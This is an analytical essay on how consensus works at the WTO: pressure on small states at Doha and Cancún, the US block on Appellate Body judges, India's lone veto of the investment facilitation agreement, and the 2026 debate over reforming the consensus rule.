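The claims about trade preferences and aid rest mainly on anonymous interviews. An African delegate said that his country let the final text pass because the EU would otherwise have taken away its preferential terms for beef and sugar. Another negotiator said that aid made up 40 or 50 per cent of some governments' budgets, so a finance minister would take a threat to it seriously even if a trade official did not. Others spoke of a threat to refuse US visas. Officials who depend on foreign goodwill have good reason to stay anonymous, but their statements often don't show whether anyone made a threat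 or they only feared one, though the fear would have been enough to keep them silent.

In other cases, the group infers pressure from timing. The United States signed an aid package with Pakistan the day after Doha ended, but it also wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Tanzania received about $3 billion in debt relief a week after the conference. But it had entered the programme in 2000 and might well have received the relief whatever its minister said at Doha.

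Academic accounts are only partly independent of these interviews. A later article by Narlikar draws on her own conversations with unnamed ambassadors in 2003, but it also cites Kwa's work on the pressures. Named witnesses and a published conversation establish that governments applied pressure at the highest level and tied the round to other benefits. Explicit threats to cut aid or existing preferences are plausible but much less certain.

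### When coalitions of weak states hold

A small state can reduce its exposure by objecting with others. The political scientist John Odell has studied when this works. In his introduction to *Negotiating Trade*, a book of case studies, he accepts that the United States and the EU dominate trade talks but argues that weaker states' negotiating choices still materially affect the results.

Odell's main example at Doha is the Like Minded Group, a coalition of about a dozen developing countries led by India. *The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition* (Odell 2006), written with Amrita Narlikar, describes how the group demanded concessions from rich countries and refused to offer anything until it received them. By the end of the conference, the group had suffered a major loss and made only small gains, although it had helped delay another loss. A coalition on patents and public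 health did better by combining demands with some willingness to bargain. It won the declaration on medicines, which Patel (2007) also cites as an example of developing countries influencing the agenda.

A strict strategy gives the other side a reason to split the coalition, because a private deal with a few members takes fewer concessions than meeting everyone's demands. Narlikar and Tussie (2003), in *Bargaining Together in Cancun*, explain that once one member leaves, the others fear being left alone and begin to leave too. A group with a long list of demands is particularly vulnerable because every item matters to at least one member. The group can hardly give anything up, and outsiders can draw members away one at a time by giving each what it wants.

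An invented example shows how quickly a coalition can unravel. Suppose a small state gains 10 if its coalition holds but loses 10 if the others give in and leave it to take the blame. A large state offers it a private deal worth 4. If *q* is the probability that the others will hold, staying is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), which is more than 4 only when *q* is above 0.7. A single defection may push every remaining member's estimate below that level, giving them all a reason to leave.

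Large members can make it safer for a small state to stay in a coalition, because they are harder to intimidate and attract much of the blame. If the small state lost only 2 instead of 10 when left exposed, it would stay whenever *q* was above one half. But a strong leader can tempt small members to leave. If they are sure that India will block the text anyway, they can take the private deal and still benefit from India's refusal. Ismail, summarising Narlikar's research, adds that large members can hold a coalition together by rewarding smaller ones, for example with better access to their markets.

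This fits what happened to the Like Minded Group. Pakistan and Malaysia had softened their opposition before Doha, and India's minister was nearly alone in the last Green Room. But Odell's conclusion about strategy comes from a single case, and the attacks of September 2001 had changed several members' relations with Washington, so a more flexible group might also have split.

### The refusal at Cancún

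Cancún provided a further test, because several new coalitions formed in the months before it. In August 2003 the United States and the EU published a joint text on agriculture that disappointed both exporters and importers of food in the developing world. Brazil and India drafted a reply, which 20 countries signed. The coalition became known as the G20, or as the G22 and G23 when its membership changed. (The G20 of large economies, which holds summits, is a different body.)

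The G20 wanted rich countries to make much deeper cuts in their farm subsidies, phase out export subsidies and open their markets. Its members disagreed about opening their own markets. Brazil and Argentina were competitive exporters, while India wanted to shield about 650 million people who depended on small farms. The group settled on a formula that required less of developing countries than of rich ones.

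The ACP states, the African Union and the least developed countries joined forces on the last day as the G90, which opposed negotiations on all four Singapore issues. Many of its members also worried about preference erosion, because their special access would be worth less if the EU lowered its tariffs for everyone. Their interests here conflicted with Brazil's, but the G90 and Brazil's coalition consulted each other and avoided open opposition.

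Four West African cotton producers, Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, had a narrower demand. The world price of cotton had halved, and they blamed the subsidies that rich countries, above all the United States, paid their own growers. They asked for these subsidies to be phased out completely, and for the least developed countries to receive financial compensation until the phase-out was finished.

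On 13 September the conference chair, Mexico's foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, issued a revised declaration. It still provided for negotiations on Singapore issues and offered neither a phase-out nor compensation on cotton. In the early hours of the next day he called nine ministers into a Green Room, but they reached no agreement. He then assembled about thirty and offered to drop investment and competition if members would negotiate on trade facilitation and procurement. The EU's trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, reportedly agreed.

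Derbez adjourned for more than an hour so that ministers could consult their groups. The ACP, African and least developed countries decided together to refuse all four topics. When the meeting resumed, their representatives reported this, and South Korea said it could not accept dropping any of them. Derbez declared no consensus was possible and closed the conference.

The collapse is weaker evidence for a small-state veto than it first appears, because South Korea, a large trading economy, was refusing the compromise too. Derbez also surprised some delegations by ending the meeting when he did. Narlikar and Tussie think consensus would have been unlikely even if members had settled the Singapore issues, because the G20 was dissatisfied with the text on agriculture. Nevertheless, the African and ACP states kept up an objection to the end against the EU's wishes, which they had not managed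 at Doha, and no negotiations began.

The pressure continued. Unnamed delegates told Narlikar and Tussie that the United States had offered some Central American members of the G20 larger import quotas and threatened to slow regional trade integration. Many observers expected the group to break up, especially because it demanded a lot and offered little, a strategy that had worked badly for the Like Minded Group. It held together because Brazil, China and India showed no sign of splitting. But within weeks Colombia, Peru, Costa Rica and some other Latin American members had left, several of them while seeking trade agreements with the United States.

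The consequences of refusing had also changed. At Doha, refusal would have left the ACP states without their waiver and all members without the medicines declaration. By Cancún the ACP states had both, and the promise of explicit consensus meant that talks on the Singapore issues could not start without their agreement. The adjournment also let the groups instruct their representatives before a deal was closed, whereas at Doha most members had gone to bed while the coordinators negotiated.

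### What refusal won

In August 2004 the General Council removed investment, competition policy and government procurement from the Doha round. Trade facilitation, the fourth topic, went forward. Derbez and Lamy had been willing to drop two topics at Cancún, so developing countries got one more removed by holding out. They also gained time to improve the terms on trade facilitation. The Trade Facilitation Agreement, concluded in 2013, lets developing countries decide which provisions they will apply later and which they will apply only after receiving help.

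The G20 gained recognition for its leaders, Brazil and India, which joined the small group that prepared the 2004 decision. This did not make the process more open to Benin. Refusal also left existing agricultural subsidies in place. Members agreed to abolish export subsidies at the Nairobi conference in 2015, but they have not agreed on new limits for domestic support, the payments that governments make to their own farmers.

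Cotton followed the same course. WTO members set up a special committee on it in 2004. At Nairobi they agreed to end export subsidies for cotton and to open markets to cotton from the least developed countries as far as existing preference schemes allowed. Donors have also financed projects in the African cotton sector. The four producers had asked for an end to domestic support and for compensation until it ended. Members had granted neither by the Abu Dhabi conference of 2024, more than twenty years after Cancún, and the central demand appears to remain unmet.

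Brazil attacked the same American subsidies through the WTO's dispute system and won in 2005. Brazil could then threaten to retaliate against American goods and patents, so the United States paid its cotton industry hundreds of millions of dollars under settlements in 2010 and 2014. Benin and Chad had joined the case as third parties, which entitled them to be heard but not to retaliate or claim compensation.

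## Who can block alone at the WTO: the United States and India

The WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, ruled for Brazil against American cotton subsidies in 2005. It could not hear such a case today, because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges since 2017. India has blocked the addition of an agreement on investment procedures to the WTO treaty since 2024, and in March 2026 it became the only member still objecting. Ehlermann and Ehring argued that only "robust, big Members" could bear the isolation of a long veto. The American and Indian objections fit that claim, but small economies have also held out a few times.

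### How the Appellate Body ran out of judges

The Appellate Body has seven seats. Its judges serve four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them hear each appeal. All WTO members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which must fill vacancies as they arise. It adopts rulings by negative consensus, which lets a single member secure a ruling's adoption. But it appoints judges by ordinary consensus, and its rules do not provide for a vote if consensus fails, so a single member can also block an appointment.

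Washington therefore only had to keep refusing while the judges' terms ran out. By late 2018 three judges remained. Two of their terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge, too few to hear an appeal. That judge's term ended a year later. *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), dates the loss of guaranteed binding appeals from 11 December 2019. Unlike most WTO rules, the court needed a new decision every few years to keep going, so a veto could empty it without any member proposing its closure.

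On 24 November 2026 other members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's seats, with Colombia speaking for 132 of them, about four fifths of the WTO's membership, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States again refused, arguing that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never negotiated. It recalled that in October it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*, by the American farm broadcaster RFD-TV, lists the cotton case among the rulings Washington objects to.

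Some other members shared parts of this criticism. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador drafted principles that would have met many of the American complaints, but the United States did not accept them. The Obama administration had already refused a second term to a South Korean judge in 2016. The first Trump administration began the block, and the Biden and second Trump administrations have continued it.

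### What the block has cost Washington

WTO disputes start before a panel, whose ruling either side may appeal. The appeals court now has no judges, and members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can block the ruling by appealing. Diplomats call this an appeal "into the void". This gives the losing side back much of the veto it had under the GATT.

Jorge Castro, who directs the WTO's legal affairs division, told a forum in September 2026 that there had been 25 such appeals, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Lester's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* had earlier said that most panel rulings ended in such appeals. Castro added that many governments choose not to appeal, so that a ruling can take effect.

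The United States has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, so it has lost a system that it used heavily. If it wins a panel ruling for its farmers, the other government can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. The lost exports are hard to estimate because nobody knows which further cases the United States would have brought, or won, if the Appellate Body had kept working.

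The block has also protected American tariffs. At the November 2026 meeting Brazil asked for a panel on two additional American duties, of 25 and 12.5 per cent, each with some exemptions. The United States objected, as any member may to a first request, but it cannot stop a second request alone. If Brazil wins, however, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The United States imposed the duties under Section 301 of its 1974 trade law, which it had used against other countries before the WTO existed. A government that can punish its trading partners this way needs a court less than a small exporter does.

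This protection has limits. In late 2025 members authorised the EU to take countermeasures against the United States in a dispute over olives, in which the United States had not appealed (*WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*, a WTO notice copied by SUFE, a Chinese university). Sixty-one members, including the EU and China, have also joined a substitute arrangement for appeals among themselves (Batra 2026, *Brics and beyond*), but it does not bind non-members, and the United States has not joined.

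The United States used a different procedural veto against Venezuela in 2021. Venezuela wanted a panel to examine American trade restrictions, and no single member could have blocked that request indefinitely by opposing it. The United States instead blocked the adoption of the meeting's agenda, so members never reached the request. Van den Bossche calls this move notorious. Any member can object to an agenda, but that right could not have helped Venezuela get its panel.

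### India and the investment agreement

The agreement that India opposes, Investment Facilitation for Development (IFD), requires governments to publish their rules on foreign investment and simplify the procedures for approving it. It does not open markets, protect investors or let them sue governments, Jose explains in *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement*. Seventy members launched the initiative in December 2017, and the participants finished the text in November 2023. By October 2026 it had 131 participants, or 79 per cent of the WTO's membership, Ungphakorn writes in Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). They have asked a dozen times to add the agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO treaty, but have failed each time because an addition requires consensus among all members.

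India blocked the first request at the Abu Dhabi conference in February 2024, and South Africa and Türkiye later joined it. South Africa dropped its objection in December 2025, when its delegates received new instructions during a meeting in Geneva, according to *WTO* (Kanth, 2025), an article for the campaign organisation Third World Network. At the same meeting, Türkiye repeated its concerns and mentioned a meeting with the EU. IISD, a Canadian research institute, reports that Türkiye's minister withdrew the country's objection at the opening of the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, and delegates gave him a standing ovation.

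By the time ministers discussed the agreement on 28 March, India was alone in opposing its addition to the treaty. The other 165 members supported adding it, according to a statement published by the EU-Africa Chamber. Only 129 members had joined the agreement by then, so the count may include some that did not object. India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal (2026), invoked Gandhi and wrote that his country had shown "the courage to stand alone".

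India argues that a group of members may not negotiate new WTO rules unless all members authorise the talks. It adds that members ruled out talks on investment when they dropped most of the Singapore issues. It also fears that agreements among some members will draw attention and staff away from agriculture and development. Van den Bossche considers India's grievances unrelated to the agreement, which would impose no obligations on India. Third World Network defends the objectors for insisting on the treaty's rules, and says the United States and the EU have themselves blocked negotiations that members had agreed to hold.

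India is relying on a decision that African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states helped to win after Cancún. Forty of the ACP Group's 64 members, including the four African cotton producers, have now joined the investment agreement. The group's position is less clear, since in its October 2026 paper on WTO reform it insisted, as India does, that such agreements stay within the WTO's mandate. But India's veto, whatever its legal merits, stops dozens of small states from getting a decision they have asked for.

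India's veto does not stop the parties from applying the agreement. On 29 March the 129 parties announced that they would start bringing it into force, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's *Members Participating in the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement*. Supporters say the reforms will benefit investors from all WTO members, so Indian firms should gain too. The agreement still has no place in WTO law, and the parties have yet to decide whether to create a fund to help poorer countries carry it out. Jose doubts that the agreement will greatly increase investment in those countries, because investors care more about a market's size and resources.

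### What India risked by standing alone

Sauvant and Aggarwal (2026), in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, warn that a lone veto harms India's reputation among foreign investors. The parties to the agreement account for over 75 per cent of world imports, they note, so its standards may become the norm whether or not India accepts them. They suggest that India could lift its veto in return for a declaration that the agreement sets no precedent. During a review of Indian trade policy in August 2026, Canada and the EU criticised India's stance, and Gambia and Costa Rica asked India to withdraw its objection (The Indian Express, 2026).

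India kept negotiating trade deals while it blocked the investment agreement. On 27 January 2026, almost two years into the blocking, it concluded negotiations on a trade agreement with the EU. In September, six months after Yaoundé, the European Commission asked EU governments to authorise the signing. In November India's commerce secretary said he hoped to sign in December and that an interim deal with the United States was nearly finished, according to Asianet Newsable's *India Targets December 2026 for Historic Free Trade Agreement with EU* (2026). The EU deal would give preferential terms to 99.5 per cent of India's exports to the bloc by value.

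In 2003 several Latin American countries had left the G20 coalition while seeking trade agreements with Washington. India kept up its objection to the investment agreement even though it was seeking trade agreements with both Washington and Brussels. The EU may have wanted access to the Indian market more than it wanted the investment agreement. Neither of India's deals was in force in November 2026, so its partners could still have made them conditional on India dropping its objection.

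### The September 2026 paper

On 12 and 13 September 2026 India hosted a summit of BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies that includes China, a leading supporter of the investment agreement. In their declaration the members recognised the importance of finding "appropriate pathways for plurilateral initiatives into the WTO legal framework". On 16 September India circulated a paper at the WTO with principles for developing safeguards. India wanted to protect the rights of members that stay out of plurilateral agreements, make special treatment for developing countries central to the rules, and keep the agreements from straining the WTO's limited budget.

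The Indian Express described the paper as a softening of India's stance and linked it to the summit and to bilateral talks with China. Before the paper appeared, an anonymous trade expert had told The Indian Express (2026) it was significant that the declaration left out "guardrails", India's own term, even though India chaired the group. Batra, an economist at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, thought the paper "more a reiteration of its earlier stand", but later in the same article she wrote that India had "altered its stand towards plurilaterals".

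In Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026), Ungphakorn's answer to whether India has softened is "Maybe yes. Maybe no." India had already talked of guardrails in March, so the summit cannot be the whole explanation. India's paper also left the safeguards for members to negotiate, which could take years if they formed part of a larger reform package. Before Yaoundé, India had also seemed to be exploring ways to let the agreement pass, according to *After Yaoundé* (2026) by the German research institute IDOS. India then blocked it. The WTO's General Council took no decisions when it met in early October, McLoone reports in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026). India had become more willing to discuss conditions, but it had not lifted its objection.

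### Has a small economy held out alone?

Georgia alone blocked Russia's application to join the WTO. The United States and the EU wanted Russia to join, and by 2011 the talks had lasted 18 years. Georgia had fought a war with Russia in 2008 over the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, and it refused its consent unless it gained some control over trade crossing their borders with Russia. Georgia's economy was less than a hundredth the size of Russia's. The WTO treaty allowed members to admit Russia by a two-thirds vote, but they let Switzerland mediate instead.

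In November 2011 Georgia and Russia agreed that a private company would monitor the trade. Georgia then lifted its objection, and Russia joined in August 2012. Georgia had won a real concession, though not the return of its own customs officers. It took until 2018 for both governments to sign contracts with the company.

Georgia had unusual advantages. Russia had banned Georgian wine and mineral water in 2006, so it had less trade left to threaten. The United States was a close supporter of Georgia and had reason not to punish it. Georgia was blocking Russia's WTO membership, which Russia could not get by signing a separate agreement with other members.

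Cuba tried something similar at the Bali conference of 2013, with the support of Bolivia, Nicaragua and Venezuela. On the last night the four rejected the final package because it no longer mentioned the American embargo on Cuba. They gave way when ministers added a sentence reaffirming that countries must not discriminate against goods in transit, though the embargo remained. Cuba, like Georgia, was confronting a country that had already cut off most of its trade and so had little left to threaten it with.

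Cases of a small economy alone stopping a new trade rule are hard to find, but meeting minutes would not show objections settled in private.

### Comparing the blockers

The table compares the United States and India with South Africa, Türkiye and Georgia. Economy sizes are rounded 2025 figures, except Georgia's, which is for 2011.

| Objector | Size of economy | Trade access others could threaten | Support at home | Outcome |
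|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Appellate Body) | $30 trillion | Little preferential access | Governments of both parties kept up the block | No new judges |
| India (investment) | $4 trillion | Deals with the EU and the United States still being completed | Minister presented it as a matter of principle | Agreement remains outside the WTO treaty |
| Türkiye (investment) | $1.5 trillion | Customs union with the EU | Unclear | Withdrew in March 2026 |
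| South Africa (investment) | $0.4 trillion | Preferential access to the EU | Unclear | Withdrew in December 2025 |
| Georgia (Russia's entry) | $15 billion | Little from Russia, which had banned key exports | Strong after the 2008 war | Consented in return for monitoring |

India has the largest economy of the three objectors to the investment agreement and has held out longest. Türkiye and South Africa had more existing access to lose, but there is no direct evidence that anyone threatened it. The same government can also yield on one matter and resist on another, as Türkiye did. At Yaoundé it joined Brazil in blocking an extension of the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. The United States badly wanted that extension, which 164 members supported according to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026).

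Support at home may help explain how long an objection lasts. In October 2020 the United States alone opposed appointing Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala as Director-General. The Biden administration dropped that objection within weeks of taking office but continued to object to new judges. Goyal's statement suggests that he expected some credit at home for India standing alone, though it does not show what Indian voters thought.

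Two vetoes are too few to establish a rule about who can block alone. The United States and India both have large markets, both receive little preferential access that others could withdraw, and both needed only to refuse a new decision, so their cases cannot show which of these factors mattered most. The other objectors in the table are only a few known examples, and their results do not consistently follow economic size. Türkiye's economy is roughly a hundred times as large as Georgia's was, yet Türkiye withdrew its objection to the investment agreement with no known concession. Georgia held out against Russia for more than three years after their war and won a concession.

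## The 2026 dispute over changing the WTO's consensus rule

Repeated vetoes have led several governments to seek changes to the consensus rule. The EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Switzerland want to make blocking harder. The United States wants groups of members to be able to bring their own agreements into the WTO despite others' objections. India, the African Group, the ACP Group and the least developed countries want to keep the rule unchanged. This looks like good evidence that consensus protects small states, since the weakest members are defending it against some of the strongest.

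### What the Yaoundé conference left undecided

Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. India blocked the investment agreement, and the ministers neither extended a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as digital downloads, nor adopted a plan for reforming the WTO.

Members first agreed to the ban in 1998 as a temporary measure, and it was due to expire in March. The United States wanted to make it permanent, while India was willing to accept two more years, according to Reuters' *WTO Talks Near Deal on Reform Roadmap Amid US-India E-Commerce Deadlock* (2026). Diplomats also discussed a four-year extension with a review clause and support for developing countries that feared losing tax revenue.

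Brazil and Türkiye were probably the two members that finally withheld consent, although India had looked like the main obstacle. Policy Interns (2026), a policy website, names them. That would be weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the American count of 164 of the 166 members in favour. The ban lapsed, and McLoone reports that the General Council had still not revived it when it met in October. Sixty-six members agreed to keep the ban among themselves.

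Because the ban was temporary, Brazil and Türkiye could end it by refusing an extension. They would have needed every other member's consent to end a permanent ban.

Ministers at Yaoundé discussed a timetable and a list of subjects for WTO reform, including decision-making. They did not expect to complete a reform there. Petter Ølberg of Norway, the ambassador leading the talks, had ruled that out months earlier, according to Reuters' *WTO chair rules out reform deal at next major meeting, document shows*. Members "got very close" to adopting the timetable and list, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the General Council meeting, 6-7 May 2026* (2026). However, Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, an article for Third World Network, reports major opposition at Yaoundé to any "tweaking" of consensus. Both accounts could be accurate, because a government can agree to discuss a rule it does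 not intend to change.

### Four kinds of proposal

In July 2026 the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, sorted the reform papers by how they would affect the consensus rule. Its note leans towards the rule's defenders, but its legal analysis mostly follows the treaty's wording.

| Aim | Main supporters | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Change how members practise consensus | EU, United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland, China; the African Group for mediation and similar tools | Mostly new procedures or an understanding among members |
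| Apply a lighter standard to some types of decision | Australia, EU | An interpretation of the treaty, which others would contest, or an amendment that all members accept |
| Let plurilateral agreements into the treaty without everyone's consent | Argentina, United States, United Kingdom, EU | An amendment that all members accept |
| Keep the text as it is | African Group, ACP Group, least developed countries, India, Congo; Paraguay in part | No change |

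Some changes of practice that sound modest would affect small delegations more than large ones. Under a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. Every member keeps its veto, but a mission with three diplomats may miss the deadline and be counted as consenting. The African Group and the United Kingdom favour referring deadlocks to ministers or capitals. This may help when an ambassador has no authority to compromise, but at Doha governments went to capitals to get around resistant ambassadors.

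Australia's proposal would set different rules for different types of decision, an approach that borrows from the International Organization for Standardization, which writes technical standards. Fundamental decisions would still fail if any member objected. Procedural and administrative decisions would fail only if an important part of the interests concerned sustained its opposition. Someone would have to decide which interests were important, and small states have reason to worry that theirs would not qualify.

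But a less demanding standard for procedural decisions could also protect a weak state from a strong one. The EU wants to stop members from using consensus to block agendas. The United States did this in 2021 to deny Venezuela a dispute panel.

### "Responsible consensus" and written reasons

The European Union's *EU Submission on WTO Reform*, from January 2026, centres on the idea of "responsible consensus". It attributes the WTO's paralysis to a "misguided practice of equating consensus with unanimity". It suggests that members could abstain constructively, letting a decision pass without supporting it, or opt out of particular obligations. It also proposes "raising the political cost of blocking decisions".

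A formal objection defeats a proposal under both consensus and unanimity, so the EU's distinction between the two rules is correct but does little to support its case. India formally objected to the investment agreement, so members applied the consensus rule correctly when they treated its objection as decisive. The EU's complaint is really about how readily some members object.

In an informal paper of June 2026, Switzerland proposed an understanding that members would not block a decision that leaves their interests unaffected and gives them no obligations to carry out. The investment agreement seems to qualify, since it would not bind India. But India fears the precedent, so it considers its interests affected. The Swiss test would change little unless someone other than the member judges whether its interests are affected, in which case the member would no longer have a full veto.

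Argentina's proposal, as Third World Network quotes it, would require a member opposing a plurilateral agreement with broad support to explain in writing that a "vital national interest" was at stake, and then prove it. The agreement would have to be open to any member that wanted to join later, and its participants would have to account for a large share of trade in the sector, for example 66 per cent.

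Requiring written reasons would make it harder to block a text merely as a bargaining tactic, and a small state with a good case might welcome the chance to put it on record. But India's trade ministry could write those reasons far more easily than a small island's could, which supports Wolfe and Ungphakorn's suspicion that having to justify a block publicly would deter mainly small countries.

The trade threshold would also favour large economies. If one member accounts for 35 per cent of trade in a sector, the other members' combined 65 per cent falls short of Argentina's example figure. That member could therefore block a decision without proving a vital interest, while a country with 0.1 per cent of the trade would have to prove one. The African Group has rejected any criterion based on market share and "consensus minus one", under which a lone objector could not block a decision.

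### Why every member must accept a change to Articles IX and X

Any member can propose an amendment to the WTO treaty. Members then have 90 days, or longer if they choose, to seek consensus on sending it to governments for acceptance. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can send it anyway. So 111 of the 166 members could put a new Article IX before every government despite India's opposition.

The new article would have no effect until all 166 governments had accepted it. Article X:2 sets this condition for changes to Article IX and to Article X itself, which covers amendments and the addition of plurilateral agreements. Protecting Article X prevents two thirds of the members from first lowering the threshold for changing the consensus rule and then changing the rule itself.

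An amendment to the consensus rule needs every member's acceptance, so a small state can block it by doing nothing. Other governments could still pressure that state, but they could not force it to decide on the last night of a conference.

Some reformers might prefer to reinterpret the consensus rule. Three quarters of the members, or 125, can adopt a binding interpretation of the treaty, but Article IX:2 forbids them to use this power to undermine the amendment rules. The South Centre concludes that an interpretation letting members override a formal objection could be challenged as a disguised amendment.

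The reformers would probably lack the votes in any case. Forty-two members can block a three-quarters majority, and the ACP Group alone has 64. Small states that voted together could therefore block decisions even under this voting rule. Each would lose its right to block alone, which small economies have rarely used successfully. They would also depend on their coalition holding together, and the Doha conference showed how easily a coalition can split.

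Australia argues that members can vote without an amendment, because Article IX:1 already directs them to do so when consensus fails. The African and ACP groups reply that three quarters of a century of practice has made consensus the working rule. Developing countries could win such votes, but the groups' resistance makes sense if they doubt, as Wolfe and Ungphakorn do, that the largest economies would comply with the results.

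The United States has suggested that some members could get around the treaty by starting an agreement outside the WTO, running it for a fixed period, and then bringing it in if it covered enough trade. If a non-party still objected, they would keep it outside. Nobody can veto the first stage, but the agreement would not automatically have access to WTO staff or dispute panels. Extending the dispute system to it would require another decision by consensus.

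Even minor WTO help for a plurilateral agreement can be contentious. In October 2026 the United States criticised Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala for agreeing to be the depositary (the official keeper of a treaty's documents) for the agreement on electronic commerce. It argued that she had no authority to do so because members had not agreed to bring it into the WTO. The EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The United States wants fewer vetoes over plurilateral agreements, but here it relied on the lack of consensus to restrict one.

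### The case for keeping the rule

In a joint paper of May 2024, the African and ACP groups argue that the treaty text provides for consensus without adjectives such as "responsible" or "flexible", according to *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026), a survey of members' submissions. Delegates from developing countries told Kanth that their governments had made concessions in the Uruguay Round to obtain this right. The claim has some merit, because the package that imposed unwelcome obligations on these countries in services and intellectual property also contained Article IX.

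Their main political argument is that consensus makes other members take them into account. The African Group calls it the only safeguard against fragmentation, and the ACP Group wants it to apply to agenda-setting as well as final decisions. The groups also distrust the EU's plan for a small steering body. The African Group and Paraguay expect small groups with decision-making powers to favour large delegations, as Green Rooms have done. The least developed countries ask for access to documents, and for listening rooms with simultaneous interpretation if members meet in smaller groups.

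India's argument is more legal. It says the WTO treaty created an "integrated" system, so a group of members may depart from it only with everyone's consent. It also argues that members can add only "trade agreements" to Annex 4, not agreements on other subjects, even those with broad support. The South Centre warns that if rich countries reopen Article X, developing countries can propose their own amendments to agreements they dislike.

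The defenders also deny that consensus caused the deadlock. They blame unequal agreements, ineffective special treatment for developing countries and promises that members have not kept. In July the WTO Secretariat circulated about 100 pages listing the instructions ministers had given since 1996. India and Pakistan complained that ministers kept repeating the same instructions without progress on matters of interest to developing countries.

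The United States replied that members had fulfilled all the mandates. The two sides may have meant different things by fulfilling a mandate, because members can negotiate as instructed without reaching an agreement, as they have on domestic farm support. The defenders' complaint is reasonable, but consensus has also helped cause this failure, since countries with large subsidies can block limits on them.

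### The case for loosening it

The reformers argue that the WTO can no longer make rules. By the EU's count, members have concluded only two multilateral agreements in 30 years. In that time, digital trade has grown and some developing economies have become large exporters. The EU says a veto over every new rule has preserved the balance of 1995, and that the WTO will become irrelevant if this continues. The United Kingdom says some members are abusing consensus to block progress, and it wants to reconsider whether matters such as appointing committee chairs should require consensus. Japan also wants to change the practice, and called in a July paper for a "fairer and more dynamic system".

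The United States accepts that no member should bear an obligation without consenting to it, and argues that the same principle should allow willing members to make agreements among themselves. USTR (2025) warns that trade negotiations "will happen, but not at the WTO" if members cannot make such agreements there.

This is a strong argument against vetoes over plurilateral agreements, because an outsider's objection prevents others from accepting duties that would not bind the outsider. The African and ACP groups answer that such agreements create a WTO with several tiers of membership. Their concern has some historical basis, because the Uruguay Round made rules compulsory on many subjects that the Tokyo Round had left to optional codes. A country that stays out of an optional agreement today may therefore worry that it will have to join later on terms others wrote.

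Washington's complaints about blocking are hard to reconcile with its refusal to let other members appoint judges to the WTO's appeals court. The EU is more consistent, since it wants the court restored. But neither objected much to consensus when it could usually get its way, as in the Uruguay Round.

Many of the formal submissions fit Third World Network's portrayal of the dispute as one between North and South. But Argentina has made one of the boldest reform proposals, most participants in the investment agreement are developing countries, and China takes a middle position, supporting flexible agreements among some members with "balanced and inclusive guardrails".

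### The talks from July to November

Japan's ambassador, Katsuro Nagai, led a day-long meeting on 22 July at which members discussed twelve sets of proposals. Some delegates told Kanth that Nagai had a conflict of interest because Japan was promoting changes, though they were prepared to work with him. India began by objecting to a late South Korean paper missing from the original notice. Nobody opposed discussing the proposals, but Brazil, Pakistan and Türkiye joined India and the African, ACP and least developed country groups in arguing that the consensus rule was not the cause of the WTO's problems. Kanth relies almost entirely on unnamed delegates and is plainly hostile to the reformers, but the positions he describes match the written submissions.

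When New Zealand suggested sorting the proposals by theme, Brazil insisted that the result should not judge where members agreed. Australia thought members could move ahead even if they disagreed about the cause of the deadlock. On 4 August the General Council's chair circulated reports from Nagai and the ambassadors leading the other reform talks. According to the reports, as Kanth quotes them, "No Member questions decision-making by consensus". This is accurate only because members mean different things by "consensus". India can affirm it as the right to object alone, while the EU can affirm it and still seek ways to overcome a lone objection.

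By October several small delegations had told the General Council that they could not keep up with the number of meetings, and the chair had promised to review the schedule. On 23 October members reviewed the month's work, including a discussion of proposals from China, India and the United Kingdom on decision-making. The WTO (2026) reported that members welcomed progress and a shift towards more substantive discussion. Ungphakorn argues in Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) that this progress is mostly activity, and that members are "keeping the discussion alive (or treading water)" until politics allows them to move. Okonjo-Iweala herself said that the reform talks were advancing "much more slowly than we'd like", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

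Members scheduled further meetings for November and a review for 9 December, ahead of the year's last General Council meeting. They are now aiming for some result at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028. The slow pace favours the rule's defenders, because the rule stays in force until members agree on another.

### Does the rule protect those who defend it?

Small states may value consensus because it helps them avoid new obligations, even if it rarely gets them what they want. The African and ACP groups' complaints about agriculture fit this explanation. Consensus helped developing countries keep three of the four Singapore issues out of the Doha round, but West African cotton producers could not use it to end American subsidies.

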